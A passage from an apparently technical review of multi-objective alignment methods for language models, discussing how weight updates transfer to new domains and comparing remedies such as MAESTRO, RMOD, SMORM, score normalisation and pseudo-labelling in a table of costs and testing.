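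The protection depends on the prompts used to calculate the gradients. If the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 0.5) on contracts, the same step lowers harmlessness there by 1. Updates that don't interfere in the training domain can therefore still interfere in a new one.

### New domains

Pseudo-labelling addresses unfamiliar prompts most directly, because it trains on prompts from the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues found large gains with it, but their models had no adjustable objective weights. To use it for multi-objective control, a developer would need a teacher model that can write answers with different balances of objectives, and a way to check those balances in the new domain.

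Another approach is to use the same training recipe in many domains. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) standardises the training of process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the finished text. It covers mathematics, human values and tutoring conversations. Success in all three would show that the recipe works on different kinds of task, since mathematics has answers that a program can check and the other two mostly don't. It wouldn't show that a scorer trained on mathematics and human values can judge tutoring, which researchers could test only by leaving tutoring out of the training data.

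MAESTRO requires extra work during training, RMOD requires it for every answer, and an example-steered reward model needs new examples whenever the standard changes. The table also includes SMORM, which uses attribute labels to make a reward model harder to exploit, and score normalisation, which evens out the objectives' influence.

| Remedy | Change addressed | Tested in a new domain? | Main cost |
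|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Weight settings that training neglects | No, only with new objectives and scorers | About 9 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| RMOD | Neglect of one objective | No | Generation about ten times slower, unless distilled |
| *Preference Orchestrator* | Prompts that need different weights | Overall quality only, without the predictor | Reward scores for the preferred answers and a small extra network |
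| Example-steered reward model | A new standard of quality | Yes, for the reward model only | Ranked examples for each standard, and longer inputs |
| Score normalisation | Unequal spreads of scores | No | Several drafts for each prompt |
| SMORM | Heavy optimisation of a reward model | Yes, without adjustable weights | Human scores for each attribute |
| Pseudo-labelling | Unfamiliar prompts | Yes, without adjustable weights | A larger teacher model and prompts from the new domain |
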